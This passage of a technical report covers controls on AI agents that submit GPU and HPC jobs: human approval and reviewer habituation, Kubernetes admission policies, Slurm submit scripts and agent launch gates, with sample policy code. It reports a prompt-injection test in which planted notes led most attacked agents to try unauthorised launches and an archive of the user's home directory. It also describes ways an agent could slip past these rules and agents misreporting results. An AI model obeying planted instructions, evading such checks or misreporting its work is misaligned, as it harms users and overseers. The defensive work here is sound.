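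*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for scientific computing that gives its agent one of three levels of autonomy. In assist mode the agent only proposes changes, in approve mode it asks before higher-risk actions, and in autopilot mode it acts without asking. The default is approve mode, in which the agent can freely read logs and edit files in the user's project but must ask before writing elsewhere, because such a write could change its own permissions. It must also ask before submitting any workflow, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

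Human approval is less of a burden than it sounds, because one workflow can contain many jobs. A single submission covered all 350 jobs in one gravitational-wave analysis on the platform. Thareja and colleagues would let an agent resubmit repaired workflows by itself only after evidence that it could do so reliably without correction. The platform can prompt users to report whether a suggested repair worked, but it had collected no answers when the paper was written.

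With ASCEND, designed by Liu and colleagues, the agent asks for approval less often. The researcher authorizes a certain amount of work at the start, and the agent comes back only if it needs more. Their proposed format includes a budget, for example two retries and 8 GPU-hours, though they have not implemented all of it. In a test with 30 deliberately bad requests, ASCEND's validator rejected 29 outright and held the other, a request for 10 node-hours, because it exceeded an automatic approval threshold of 8. The validator also refused 3 of 14 legitimate requests, because it mistook warnings about forbidden actions in comments and documentation for the actions themselves. The fine-tuning job needs one node for 24 hours, so the validator would hold it too if the agent submitted it that way.

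ASCEND's approach preserves the speed that makes agents useful. In one recorded case, a repaired job started 29 seconds after the previous one failed. Even a two-minute review that began immediately would have made that gap about five times as long. But the researcher has to anticipate at the start what the agent will need. ASCEND's browser interface also cannot show a prompt for each command, so it runs the agent with its commands approved in advance. A site that relies on the agent program's prompts could lose them in such a mode without noticing.

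### Whether approval survives volume

Suppose a lab runs 16 agents and each submits 10 jobs an hour. At two minutes per review, reviewing them all would take 16 × 10 × 2 = 320 minutes every hour, more than five people could do without a break. Because agents also work at night, covering all 168 hours of the week would take about 22 people on 40-hour weeks.

Some agents submit jobs slowly enough for a person to review every one. At two minutes per job, reviewing all 150 jobs in Safdar and Saadeldin's project would have taken about five hours over ten weeks. But users running coding agents on Harvard's cluster submitted roughly 4 million jobs in 26 days, or about 6,300 an hour. If agents had submitted even a tenth of these, reviewing them at the same pace would have occupied 21 people around the clock.

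One reviewer could handle the lab's 160 jobs an hour by working as fast as Hossain's volunteers, who took 16 seconds per request when given a short description. But those volunteers approved more than half of the unsafe requests.

Data from coding agents suggest that attention also declines with repetition. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported earlier in 2026 that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. A high acceptance rate does not prove carelessness, since most commands are probably safe. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands overall, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each job would reach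 50 jobs in less than two hours.

The testers were not protecting their own projects, so a researcher with an allocation to lose might be more careful. Anthropic also used the results to justify a change to Claude Code. Since August, an automated classifier has decided on most commands by default for several types of subscription. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. In an earlier and much smaller test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. An Arizona researcher would have to change the default, because a classifier's decision is not the user's explicit approval.

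Other studies support the same conclusion, though each has limits. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that requested changes halved, from 11.2% to 5.6%. Better code could explain part of this. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that automatic approval had contributed to 80 of its 290 incidents. Some users had turned prompts off because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session.

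None of these studies tested people approving GPU jobs, which are larger and usually less frequent than shell commands. But together they make it doubtful that a person could review 30 jobs an hour all day and still notice the rare bad one.

### Fewer and larger decisions

Defenders of human approval can accept all this and ask people for fewer decisions. The simplest way is to require approval only for jobs above a threshold. If 5% of the lab's 160 jobs an hour exceed 100 GPU-hours, someone has to review 8 jobs an hour, which takes 16 minutes. To keep an agent from splitting a large job into small ones, the threshold should apply to the total GPU-hours since the last approval. The number of reviews then depends on GPU-hours rather than the number of jobs. At one approval per 100 GPU-hours, a project with EIDF's 12-GPU quota would need at most about 20 approvals a week, even if its agents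 submitted thousands of jobs. The approver could spend ten minutes on each.

A person can also approve a batch of jobs in advance. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes agent systems that ask for approval of a plan instead of each step. People seem to engage more with plans. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections may have been about preference, not safety, but they suggest that users had at least considered the plan. For GPU jobs, a batch approval could specify the program, the container image, the largest permitted job, a total budget and an expiry date. Anything outside those limits would need a new decision. *Options, Not Clicks* applies the same idea to "Always Allow", which in its system covers only a specific boundary, not every future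 use of a tool.

A batch approval gives the agent some freedom within the approved limits. That suits a hyperparameter search, where the agent runs the same program many times with different settings, but it is riskier when the agent writes new code for each run. Batch approval also conflicts with Arizona's rule if the agent chooses each job based on the results of the last one.

For the largest jobs, a site can require a second approver. Only this measure directly addresses the malicious insider, because the person asking for the GPUs no longer has the final say. The second approver needs a credential that neither the user nor the agent can use. In Slurm, the approver should be an administrator or a service with administrator rights. An account coordinator, who manages a lab's account, can also hold jobs, but SchedMD treats that as a user's hold.

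Two approvers would still miss most dangerous requests if neither looks closely. If each independently caught 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, the pair would catch about 25%. If each missed 24.2%, also independently, as Hossain's volunteers did with the best interface, the pair would miss about 6%. Both estimates for the pair are optimistic, because a second approver is likely to look less carefully after seeing that a colleague has agreed. A site could reduce that effect by hiding the first decision until the second person has decided.

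## The case for automatic policy checks in Kubernetes and Slurm

An automatic policy check applies the same test to every request, so it avoids the loss of attention that makes human approval unreliable. It is also much faster. According to Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices*, a webhook should typically answer a request within milliseconds, while even a hurried human review takes several seconds.

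Rules can also be more precise than quotas. A quota of 12 GPUs admits any 8-GPU job that fits within the unused portion. A rule could allow an agent 8 GPUs for 12 hours with an approved container image, hold the same job for approval if the agent requests 24 hours, and refuse it if the image is unknown. Because the rule is text, colleagues can review a change before it takes effect and test it on past requests to see how it would have handled them.

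There is little direct evidence of how well such rules handle agents' jobs. The closest is the test of ASCEND's validator, which stopped every bad request but also some legitimate ones. The result is encouraging, but the validator's designers also chose the bad requests.

### Admission webhooks in Kubernetes

A webhook is the most flexible way to add a rule to Kubernetes. The site runs a small web service and registers it with the API server. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* describes what happens next:

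1. The API server compares each request with the webhook's matching rules, which list operations (create, update, delete or connect) and types of object.
2. If the request matches, the API server sends the service a document with the operation, the authenticated username and groups, the new object and, for an update, the old object.
3. The service replies that it allows or refuses the request. It can add an error message or warnings for the agent to read.
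4. A mutating webhook that allows the request can also return a patch, which is a list of edits to the object.

The API server calls mutating webhooks one after another, in no guaranteed order, and then calls validating webhooks in parallel. If one mutating webhook adds a 24-hour deadline to a job, another may remove it, so a site that relies on the deadline needs a validating rule that checks it is still there.

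The matching rules also need care, because a rule for all resources does not cover subresources, which are separate addresses for parts of an object, such as its status. But by default, a rule written for one version of an object also applies to requests made through equivalent versions.

The API server waits 10 seconds for the webhook to respond, unless the site sets a different timeout between 1 and 30 seconds. If the call fails or times out, the server refuses the request under the default failure policy, `Fail`, or lets it continue under `Ignore`.

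### Rules inside the API server

Running a webhook means keeping another production service available, and each call adds delay. Kubernetes (2023) presented ValidatingAdmissionPolicy as a compromise that avoids both problems by evaluating the rules inside the API server. The feature has been stable since version 1.30.

Its rules use the Common Expression Language (CEL), which Google developed for security and policy. According to SUSE's *Introduction to CEL*, a CEL program has no side effects and always terminates. These properties matter when a site's own rules run inside the server that handles every change to the cluster.

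Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* divides a policy into up to three objects. The policy object holds the logic, an optional parameter object holds values such as a GPU limit, and a binding sets where the policy applies and what happens when a request fails it. Two labs can therefore share one rule but have different limits. If several bindings or parameter objects match a request, the request must pass under all of them.

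An expression can read the old and new versions of an object, the requester's identity, the parameters and the namespace, and it can check whether the requester holds a particular permission. It cannot add up the other jobs in a project or query an outside allocation database, so those tasks still need a quota or a webhook.

MutatingAdmissionPolicy, the counterpart for editing requests, became stable in version 1.36. According to its design document, Kubernetes' *KEP-3962*, it is not expected ever to support calls to external systems. The Kubernetes project recommends CEL policies where they suffice and webhooks for more complex logic.

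### Gatekeeper and Kyverno

OPA Gatekeeper and Kyverno are policy engines that supply the webhook service, so the site only has to write rules. Gatekeeper's first policy language was Rego, which comes from the Open Policy Agent project. Alemdar (2023) notes that Rego can be difficult to write or even understand at first. OPA Gatekeeper's *Validating Admission Policy* describes support for both Rego and CEL, and a command-line tool, `gator`, that checks objects against the policies before deployment.

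Kyverno has moved to CEL altogether. It has separate policy types for validating, editing, generating and deleting objects and for verifying images. Its rules can also look up other objects in the cluster. Kyverno deprecated the older policy types in version 1.19, released in August, and planned to remove them in version 1.20, expected in November (Kyverno, 2026).

This change shows that policy code needs maintenance. Big Bang's *Add support for new Kyverno policy types before October 2026 EOL*, a planning ticket on a US defence software site, lists about 50 policies to rewrite, each as a separate task. The engines also need maintenance; Kyverno 1.18 included fixes for several security vulnerabilities (Kyverno, 2026).

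| Mechanism | Where rules run | Language | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission webhook | A service the site runs | Any | Stable |
| ValidatingAdmissionPolicy | API server | CEL | Stable since 1.30 |
| MutatingAdmissionPolicy | API server | CEL | Stable since 1.36 |
| Gatekeeper | Its own webhook service; can also use ValidatingAdmissionPolicy | Rego or CEL | Supports both languages |
| Kyverno | Its own webhook service | CEL | New policy types stable; old ones deprecated in 1.19 |

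ValidatingAdmissionPolicy is enough for the rules in this section. A policy engine is more useful to a site that also wants to scan existing objects, check image signatures or look up data elsewhere in the cluster.

### Slurm's submit plugin

Slurm's equivalent is the submit plugin, which runs inside the controller. A site can write one in C, but SchedMD generally recommends Lua, a small scripting language. The script must be named `job_submit.lua` and define two functions. Slurm calls `slurm_job_submit` for each new job and `slurm_job_modify` when someone tries to change an existing one. Either function can edit the request, log it, accept it or return an error.

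The submission function receives the job's fields before Slurm fills in defaults. They include the nodes, time limit, GPU request, partition and the text of any batch script. An unset field appears as `nil` or a special number, so a rule can tell that a user gave no time limit. The function can read environment variables only for `sbatch` jobs, because `salloc` and `srun` do not send them to the controller. The available fields vary between Slurm versions. SchedMD refers administrators to the source code for the list, and an administrator on the Slurm mailing list says he always checks there (Nielsen 2023, *Lua plugin job_desc fields*).

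Slurm has a second kind of plugin, the client filter, which runs inside the `sbatch`, `salloc` and `srun` commands. It can read every command-line option, and a slow check there does not hold up the controller. But SchedMD's *cli_filter Plugin API* warns sites not to rely on it for security, because a user can run the command with a configuration that leaves the filter out. An agent with a shell can do the same. Client filters are good for warning about problems before a job is submitted, but a submit plugin has to repeat any check that must be enforced.

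### How Slurm-bridge admits a pod

The admission controller in SchedMD's Slurm-bridge hands pods in chosen namespaces to Slurm. An administrator can list these namespaces or select them by label. Slurm-bridge submits a placeholder job to Slurm for each pod, but the pod still runs with its Kubernetes identity.

According to SchedMD's *User Management in Slurm-bridge*, the bridge by default submits the placeholder as SlurmUser, Slurm's own service account. A Slurm rule or limit for one agent's account would then not apply to the agent's pods. An annotation (a note attached to the pod) can name a different Slurm user, but an agent that writes its own pods could name any user.

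For clusters with many users, SchedMD recommends using Kyverno to fill in the annotation. A script copies each user's Slurm name and account from the site's identity system into the user's namespace, in an object that the user cannot edit. Whenever someone creates or changes a pod, Kyverno reads this object and overwrites the annotation to match. Other policies reject pods that specify the wrong partition or quality of service. If each agent has its own namespace, the same setup can tie the agent's pods to its own Slurm account.

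### One policy in two languages

Suppose the site gives agents their own Kubernetes namespaces and Slurm users. It allows each agent job at most 8 GPUs and 24 hours, accepts only approved images, and holds anything above 100 GPU-hours for a person to release. In CEL, the policy could look like this:

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: agent-jobs.example.org
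spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: ["batch"]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["CREATE", "UPDATE"]
      resources: ["jobs"]
  matchConditions:
  - name: new-or-changed-spec
    expression: "oldObject == null || object.spec != oldObject.spec"
  variables:
  - name: pod
    expression: "object.spec.template.spec"
  - name: containers
    expression: >-
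      variables.pod.containers + (has(variables.pod.initContainers)
      ? variables.pod.initContainers : [])
  - name: gpus
    expression: >-
      object.spec.parallelism * variables.containers.map(c,
      quantity(c.?resources.?limits[?'nvidia.com/gpu'].orValue('0'))
      .asInteger()).sum()
  - name: seconds
    expression: "object.spec.?activeDeadlineSeconds.orValue(999999999)"
  validations:
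  - expression: "variables.gpus <= 8 && variables.seconds <= 86400"
    message: "Agent jobs may use at most 8 GPUs for 24 hours"
  - expression: >-
      !has(variables.pod.resourceClaims) && variables.containers.all(c,
      c.?resources.?limits.orValue({}).all(r,
      r in ['cpu', 'memory', 'nvidia.com/gpu']))
    message: "Request GPUs as nvidia.com/gpu"
  - expression: >-
      variables.containers.all(c,
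      c.image in ['registry.example.org/train@sha256:9b2e...'])
    message: "Use an approved image"
  - expression: >-
      request.userInfo.username == 'release-service' ||
      (oldObject == null && (object.spec.suspend ||
      variables.gpus * variables.seconds <= 360000))
    message: "Over 100 GPU-hours: submit suspended. Only the approver edits jobs"
```

A short binding, not shown, applies the policy to the agents' namespaces with the action `Deny`. The policy calculates the GPU count by multiplying the GPUs in each pod by `parallelism`, the number of pods the Job may run at once. The count includes setup containers, so it may overstate the total. The policy treats a missing deadline as a very large number, so a job without one fails the time limit. The long code after `sha256:` (shortened here) is the image's digest, a fingerprint of its contents. It always identifies the same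 image, even if someone later points a name such as `train:latest` to a different one.

The policy covers Jobs rather than individual pods because a controller creates a Job's pods under its own identity, so a pod request would not show who submitted the Job. The site must therefore also give agents permission to create Jobs but not pods or other objects that start pods.

The Lua version for Slurm is:

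```lua
local agents = { [61001] = true }
local images = { ["/images/sha256-9b2e..."] = true }

local function refuse(text)
  slurm.log_user(text)
  return slurm.ERROR
end

function slurm_job_submit(job, partitions, uid)
  if not agents[job.user_id] then return slurm.SUCCESS end

  local other = (job.tres_per_job or "") .. (job.tres_per_socket or "")
             .. (job.tres_per_task or "")
  local per_node = tonumber(string.match(
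    job.tres_per_node or "gres/gpu:0", "^gres[:/]gpu:(%d+)$"))
  if not per_node or other:find("gpu") or job.array_inx
     or job.shared == 0 then
    return refuse("Use --gpus-per-node, no job array, no --exclusive")
  end

  local gpus = per_node * job.max_nodes
  if gpus > 8 or job.time_limit > 1440 then
    return refuse("Agent jobs may use at most 8 GPUs for 24 hours")
  end
  if not images[job.container or ""] then
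    return refuse("Use an approved image")
  end
  if gpus * job.time_limit > 6000 then
    job.partition = "agent-review"
  end
  return slurm.SUCCESS
end

function slurm_job_modify(job, record, partitions, uid)
  if agents[uid] then return slurm.ERROR end
  return slurm.SUCCESS
end
```

Slurm measures time limits in minutes, so 100 GPU-hours becomes 6,000 GPU-minutes. The script accepts only one way of requesting GPUs, because a job array or exclusive use of a node could give the agent more GPUs than the script counted. Slurm's container option takes a path, not a digest, so the site has to keep approved images in a read-only directory and name each one after its digest.

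To hold large jobs for approval, the script moves them to `agent-review`, a partition that the site has configured to accept jobs but not start them. An approver with administrator rights then moves each approved job to an ordinary partition. The Kubernetes policy instead requires the agent to submit large jobs in a suspended state, because a validating policy cannot edit requests.

Both versions are sketches for a site to adapt and test. They limit each job separately, so the site still needs a cap on total use. They verify which image and script a job starts with, but not whether `finetune.py` fine-tunes the intended model.

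### An accepted request and a refused one

The agent submits the fine-tuning job to Kubernetes with one pod, 8 GPUs, a deadline of 86,400 seconds, the approved image and `suspend` set to true. The GPU count and the deadline pass because they are at their limits, not over them, and the resource names and the image pass too. The job could use 8 × 86,400 = 691,200 GPU-seconds, which is above the threshold of 360,000, but it passes the last rule because it is already suspended. Kubernetes stores the job without creating a pod. When the researcher approves the job, the release service sets `suspend` to false, the policy checks the job again, and the pod can start. A 12-hour version would use 345,600 GPU-seconds and could start without approval.

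Suppose the agent has copied its settings from a larger project and asks for two such pods. The policy counts 2 × 8 = 16 GPUs and refuses the request. The agent receives the message about 8 GPUs and 24 hours, which is enough for it to correct the mistake. An agent trying to evade the rule learns the limit from the same message, which is another reason to cap total use.

In Slurm, asking for two nodes would fail the same way. The original Slurm script from the running example would also fail because it doesn't specify a container image. Once the agent added one, Slurm would accept the job and place it in `agent-review`.

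### Failing open or closed

A common objection is that a check can break. A webhook that fails closed stops legitimate jobs during an outage, while one that fails open leaves the rule unenforced until the service recovers. With the second setting, a lab whose agents submit 160 jobs an hour would let 40 through unchecked in a 15-minute outage.

Failing closed is usually the better choice for agents' GPU jobs, since those jobs can wait, but it is dangerous when a webhook covers too much. The Kubernetes documentation describes a webhook that blocks its own replacement pods after a node fails, so the service cannot restart. Operators can avoid this by excluding the webhook's own namespace and system components from its scope. Since version 1.37, the API server has also skipped webhooks by default for certain authentication and authorization requests, because intercepting them could block access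 to the cluster's login system.

ValidatingAdmissionPolicy has no separate service that can fail, but its failure policy still determines what happens when an expression produces an error. The Kubernetes documentation suggests letting mutating webhooks fail open and then checking the final object with a validating rule. Slurm-bridge needs that second check because, if Kyverno's mutating webhook failed open, a pod could keep a Slurm username that the agent had written. A separate validating rule should reject any pod whose Slurm username does not match its namespace.

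Policies created through the API also offer no protection until someone creates them, and anyone with sufficient privileges can delete them. In version 1.36, Kubernetes (2026) introduced policies that the API server loads from files on disk before it accepts any requests, and the feature moved to beta in version 1.37 (Kubernetes, 2026). These policies cannot be deleted through the API, and they can protect other policies from deletion. Kubernetes' *KEP-5793* gives the example of a basic security rule that stays in force even if someone accidentally deletes Gatekeeper or Kyverno. The main drawbacks are that file-based policies cannot use parameter objects and that each API server needs its own copy of the files.

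Slurm does not start if its Lua script is invalid. If someone breaks or removes the script while the controller is running, Slurm keeps using the last version that worked. This is safer than having no rules, but an administrator who makes a typing error when saving a new limit may believe the new limit is in force when the old one still applies.

### Load on the controller

Slurm's plugin runs while the controller holds internal locks, and only one copy can run at a time. Harvard's cluster received 7.1 million jobs in 26 days, or about 3.2 a second. At that rate, a script that took 10 milliseconds per job would occupy the controller about 3% of the time, and one that made a one-second database query for each job could never keep up. Bursts are harder to handle. If an agent submitted 10,000 jobs at once, checking them would take 100 seconds even at 10 milliseconds each.

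The script should therefore do only quick comparisons. A separate program can query the allocation database every few minutes and save the result locally, or a client filter can give an early warning. Capping the number of jobs an agent may submit also helps, though Slurm applies such limits after the plugin has run.

In Kubernetes, mutating webhooks add the most delay because the API server calls them in sequence. If three webhooks with the failure policy `Ignore` each time out at the default 10 seconds, they could delay a request by 30 seconds. The Kubernetes project recommends short timeouts, narrow matching rules and several copies of the webhook service behind a load balancer.

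### Exemptions and later changes

Every site needs some exemptions, but they should depend on something an agent cannot change, such as a namespace label set by an administrator or a special permission. According to the Kubernetes documentation, users can avoid a webhook that selects objects by label, because they can set the labels themselves. One example policy in the documentation also skips any deployment labelled `exempt`. An agent could escape that rule by copying or inventing the label, though the exemption may be fine among colleagues who trust each other. For emergencies, the documentation gives an example in which the API server skips a webhook only for users who hold a "breakglass" permission.

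A job can also change after the check. In Kubernetes, an agent could submit a Job with one pod and later raise `parallelism` to 8. A policy that covered only `CREATE` would not check that change, so the example also covers `UPDATE` and lets only the release service change the specification. This also prevents an agent from enlarging a suspended job after approval. The Slurm script refuses all changes by agents, which is simple but blocks harmless ones, such as shortening a time limit.

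Neither version rechecks existing jobs when the site tightens a rule. Gatekeeper can help with its audit mode, which continuously scans objects already in the cluster and lists violations, according to AppSecSanta's *OPA Gatekeeper*. Somebody still has to decide which running jobs to stop.

### Errors in the rules, audit mode and tests

Policy rules are code and can have bugs. Kubernetes checks a policy's expressions for mistakes such as a misspelled field, but it only reports a warning and still puts the policy into effect. Such a mistake could block every matching job if the failure policy is `Fail`, whereas under `Ignore` the rule would let them all through. The check also does not cover custom object types, which many sites use for distributed training. Even official examples can be wrong. In *job_submit.lua.example script error* (Nielsen, 2022), an administrator reported that Slurm's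 sample script used a logging call that was not supported in the modification function.

A correct rule can also become outdated. Kubernetes pods can now obtain GPUs through resource claims, which are separate objects that describe the devices a pod needs. A rule that counted only `nvidia.com/gpu` would count zero GPUs in such a pod. The example therefore rejects pods that use resource claims or any resource name it does not recognize. A site that wants to support claims has to write a rule that counts them.

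Tests catch many of these errors before they affect users. A useful set includes requests on both sides of each limit and requests that describe GPUs in unusual ways:

| Test request from an agent | Kubernetes | Slurm |
|---|---|---|
| 8 GPUs for 12 hours, approved image | Accept | Accept |
| 8 GPUs for 24 hours, not suspended | Refuse | Hold for approval |
| 16 GPUs for 1 hour | Refuse | Refuse |
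| 1 GPU, no time limit | Refuse | Refuse |
| 1 GPU for 1 hour, unknown image | Refuse | Refuse |
| GPUs through a resource claim (Kubernetes) or a job array (Slurm) | Refuse | Refuse |
| Larger GPU request for a job awaiting approval | Refuse | Refuse |

The site should run these tests after every change to the rules and before each upgrade, since an upgrade can change where a rule applies. For example, AppSecSanta notes that Gatekeeper 3.22 changed the default set of namespaces in which it enforces ValidatingAdmissionPolicy.

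Tests cover only the cases someone has thought of, so a site should also try a new rule on real jobs before enforcing it. In Kubernetes, the policy binding can use `Warn` and `Audit` instead of `Deny`. The API server then admits the job, warns the client and records the violation in the audit log. In Slurm, the job submit script can log what it would have refused and return success.

The example policy has a flaw that this step would catch on a cluster with Kueue. Kueue holds and releases Jobs by changing their `suspend` field, but the policy lets only the release service change it, so Kueue couldn't start agents' jobs. Every test in the table could pass without revealing the problem, but the audit log would show it as soon as Kueue tried to release a job. Letting Kueue's account change that one field would fix it.

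Audit mode is less useful for finding bad jobs that a rule would admit, because those jobs leave no violation in the log. To find them, the site has to test the rule with its own bad requests, preferably written with help from someone who did not write the rule.

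## Submission checks built specifically for agents

Policy code in the scheduler or API server runs only when a job arrives. By then it has no access to the command that produced the job, and it can't identify the agent if the agent used the researcher's account. Some designers therefore place a launch gate in the agent's tool path to check each command before it runs. The gate has access to the agent's identity, the exact command and the directory it would run in.

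A gate on the agent's side can also run under the user's own account, without administrator rights, so a research group can adopt one without waiting for its computing centre. Metere points out that administrators are reluctant to add plugins or kernel modules to a production cluster, since someone has to review them, install them on every node and maintain them through every upgrade.

However, users can bypass a launch gate by running an agent program without it, a problem RCAC also found with its settings files. The gate therefore works better for users who want to guard against their own agents than for a centre that needs to restrict what its users do.

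### Metere's launch gate

Metere's gate, published in October 2026, is part of Enclawed, a security system for agents. It recognizes launch commands for the schedulers Slurm, Moab and Flux, but not for Kubernetes. It also recognizes launch commands for MPI, the standard way to run a program as many cooperating processes, called ranks.

1. The agent program passes the gate the command, the working directory, the agent's identity and any environment settings. The gate will answer "allow" or "refuse" with a reason code, and it never edits the command.
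2. The gate splits the line into separate commands and follows each one through wrappers and scripts to find what it would really start. It does this by reading the text, without running anything.
3. It looks for a launcher. For `sbatch`, it reads the batch script and combines the `#SBATCH` lines with the options on the command line. A line in the script cannot raise a limit that the command line set. The gate then searches the rest of the script for further launches.
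4. It extracts the program, the number of ranks and nodes, the time limit, the partition and the account.
5. It compares these with the site's policy, which can list permitted schedulers, programs, partitions and accounts, cap the ranks, nodes and time, and forbid the agent to cancel jobs. A missing list imposes no restriction, while an empty one permits nothing.
6. It charges the job's node-hours to a ledger with a lifetime budget. A launch inside an allocation that the agent already holds costs nothing extra.

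At any of these steps, the gate refuses anything it cannot fully interpret, such as an unrecognized option, a launch argument whose value depends on an unresolved variable, or a change to the settings that determine which program a name refers to.

The fine-tuning job would use 24 node-hours (1 node × 24 hours). With a budget of 100 node-hours, the agent could launch four such jobs and the gate would refuse the fifth. The running total also stops an agent from getting around the limit by splitting a large job into small ones, which ASCEND's validator could not prevent. But the fields that Metere lists include nodes and not GPUs, so a request for one GPU on a shared node would apparently count for as many node-hours as a request for all eight. A site that budgets in GPU-hours would have to add a GPU count.

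The program is harder to check. For `python finetune.py`, the gate checks whether the script, not Python, is on the list of permitted programs. It matches the script's location, not its contents, so Metere tells sites to install permitted code in a directory that the job's account cannot write to. That suits a simulation program that changes once a year. An agent doing machine learning research usually writes its own training script and edits it between runs, so the site would have to either review and install each version or permit a directory that the agent can write to and give up control over what runs there.

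The gate also depends on parsing commands correctly. Metere's tests caught a version that read a request for 2 nodes with 32 processes each as 2 ranks instead of 64. Another flaw allowed the gate to check one script while the scheduler ran a different one after a change of directory, so the gate now refuses relative script paths in that case. Strict parsing will also reject some harmless commands. A site can count these by first running the gate in a mode that records its decisions without blocking anything.

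### The test with 16 agents

Metere tested the gate with 16 agents running on Gemma 4, a small model with 8 billion parameters. Each agent had to measure the pressure of a simulated fluid at a different temperature using LAMMPS, a molecular simulation program. The policy permitted only MPI launches of LAMMPS on a single rank. Two agents had to read notes containing planted instructions, and two more had the same instructions in their prompts. The instructions were to launch a 64-rank job and a batch job that would archive the user's home directory.

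In the main run, three of the four attacked agents obeyed, and one of them tried again after a refusal. The gate refused all 5 planted launches and allowed the other 20. Over five runs with the same agents, it refused all 24 planted launches and allowed all 108 legitimate ones.

The gate did what its policy required, but the test was easy. The planted jobs requested 64 times the permitted number of ranks or used a scheduler that the policy prohibited. A harder test would plant a job that fits the policy. The gate always gives the same answer to the same command, so repeating the attacker's unchanged orders added little evidence. The legitimate launches were also nearly identical, so the 108 correct approvals are little evidence of how often the gate would refuse a working researcher's scripts. All the agents ran on one computer. Metere's company sells the hardware security device that the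 full system uses, though it has published the gate's code and the experiment scripts for others to check.

The gate did not affect the quality of the agents' scientific work, which was poor. In the main run, 15 of the 16 agents simulated the right temperature, but only 5 reported the correct pressure to within 1%. Some reported a sum instead of an average, and one reported zero because its search found no matches. In an earlier run, where the prompt described the settings in prose, 12 of the 16 agents used the program's default settings but labelled the result with the temperature they should have used. None of the 16 reported a correct pressure.

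Every wrong result came from a launch the gate had allowed. Metere found the errors only by recalculating each pressure from the simulation logs, and recommends that sites do the same for any result that matters. Sites should also fix the inputs themselves and run the job under an account the agent cannot use. For the fine-tuning job, the equivalent would be to evaluate the finished model independently instead of accepting the agent's score.

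### How common such gates are

Metere also surveyed 23 other systems, most of which let agents use clusters or restrict what agents can do. By Metere's classification, 14 have no deterministic gate (one that decides by fixed rules alone). One of these is a prototype tool server from Purdue that gives an agent access equivalent to a remote login. Five systems have a partial gate, and two have a complete one: a tool server for a single site and Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which is not specific to schedulers. The remaining two are hard to classify. None of the 23 supervises a job's processes after launch, which Enclawed does with leases.

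The survey compares systems on five capabilities, all of them features of Enclawed, so it is unsurprising that only Enclawed has all five. Some of the others, such as a blockchain service for supercomputers, were never meant to govern agents. The count of missing gates is more useful than the ranking, because it suggests that most software connecting agents to clusters leaves the decision to allow a job to the model or to the scheduler's existing limits.

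### Fixed templates and dry runs

A designer can avoid the difficulty of parsing arbitrary commands by not letting the agent write them. *LARA-HPC* (Dawson, Beal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the materials-simulation system LARA does this. A person writes a job template for each machine. In the published example, the template fixes the account, the queue and a two-hour time limit, and the agent can fill in only the number of nodes, processes and threads. Metere notes that the system has no hard caps on these values, so a site would have to add a maximum number of nodes.

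Before submission, LARA checks the syntax of the agent's code and its use of the simulation library, then performs a dry run. The simulation program reads the inputs, sets up the calculation and estimates its memory use, but stops before the computationally demanding part. In one case, the dry run caught a request to give a single hydrogen atom a magnetic moment that would need more electrons than the atom has. The code was valid, so a syntax check would have missed the error.

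A dry run can also correct the size of a request. An agent was preparing a 291-atom simulation of a water molecule on a surface. A first dry run estimated that a single process would need about 197 GB of memory. The researcher planned to run four processes per node on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which left about 6,656 MB for each process. Further dry runs showed that each would need 6,935 MB on 8 nodes but only 5,473 MB on 10, so the agent recommended 10 without first queueing a job that would have failed.

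Fixed tools become restrictive when the research changes direction, because the agent cannot try a method that has no tool. Dawson and colleagues therefore let LARA's agent generate new workflow code, and rely on validation to make that safe enough. Generating code brings back some of the uncertainty that templates removed. They also planned for a second agent to review whether the workflow matched the user's request, but had not fully implemented this phase. The evidence so far consists of worked examples, with no measured error rate.

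A dry run is best at catching honest mistakes. If a hijacked agent submits a valid simulation that nobody asked for, the dry run will succeed. The check also depends on the program's developers having built a suitable dry-run mode. A training script would need its own version, perhaps one that loads the model and data, estimates GPU memory and stops before the first training step.

### A range of resources instead of a command

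The agent's request can be looser still. In the system that Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diamond Agent*, tested on four US supercomputers, the agent submits a range for each resource, from the minimum a job needs to the maximum it could usefully employ. The user can write the range or let a model draft it. The rest of the process involves no model:

1. Nine categories of fixed rules remove every site and partition where the job cannot or may not run. They cover authorization, hardware type, time limits and user limits, among other things.
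2. For each remaining option, the system starts from the top of the range and reduces the request to what the site allows and has free, but never below the minimum.
3. It discards options whose predicted cost exceeds what the user has let this job spend at that site.
4. It estimates the waiting, preparation and running time for the rest, and submits the job to the option that should finish first.

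To test the rules, Xie and colleagues requested at least 200 GB of memory per accelerator, which no site could provide. Every site rejected the request, and the system gave a reason for each rejection. This was the only deliberately bad request they report. Their other experiments measured speed and reliability, so they provide little evidence of how the rules would hold up against a hijacked agent.

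A request that stays within the limits set by the rules may still result in a poor choice of GPU count. In one of the speed tests, a model drafted a range of 1 to 4 GPUs for a training job, and the system chose 4. The job took 345 seconds on average from submission to completion, compared with 58 seconds on a single GPU. Training was faster on four GPUs, but the job waited much longer for them.

Because the system starts from the top of the range, an agent that inflates its maximum will receive as many GPUs as the site limits, the free capacity and the user's budget permit. The budget is therefore the main safeguard against a bad request. The system also does not sandbox the user's code, so it can approve 8 GPUs for `finetune.py` but has no control over what the script does.

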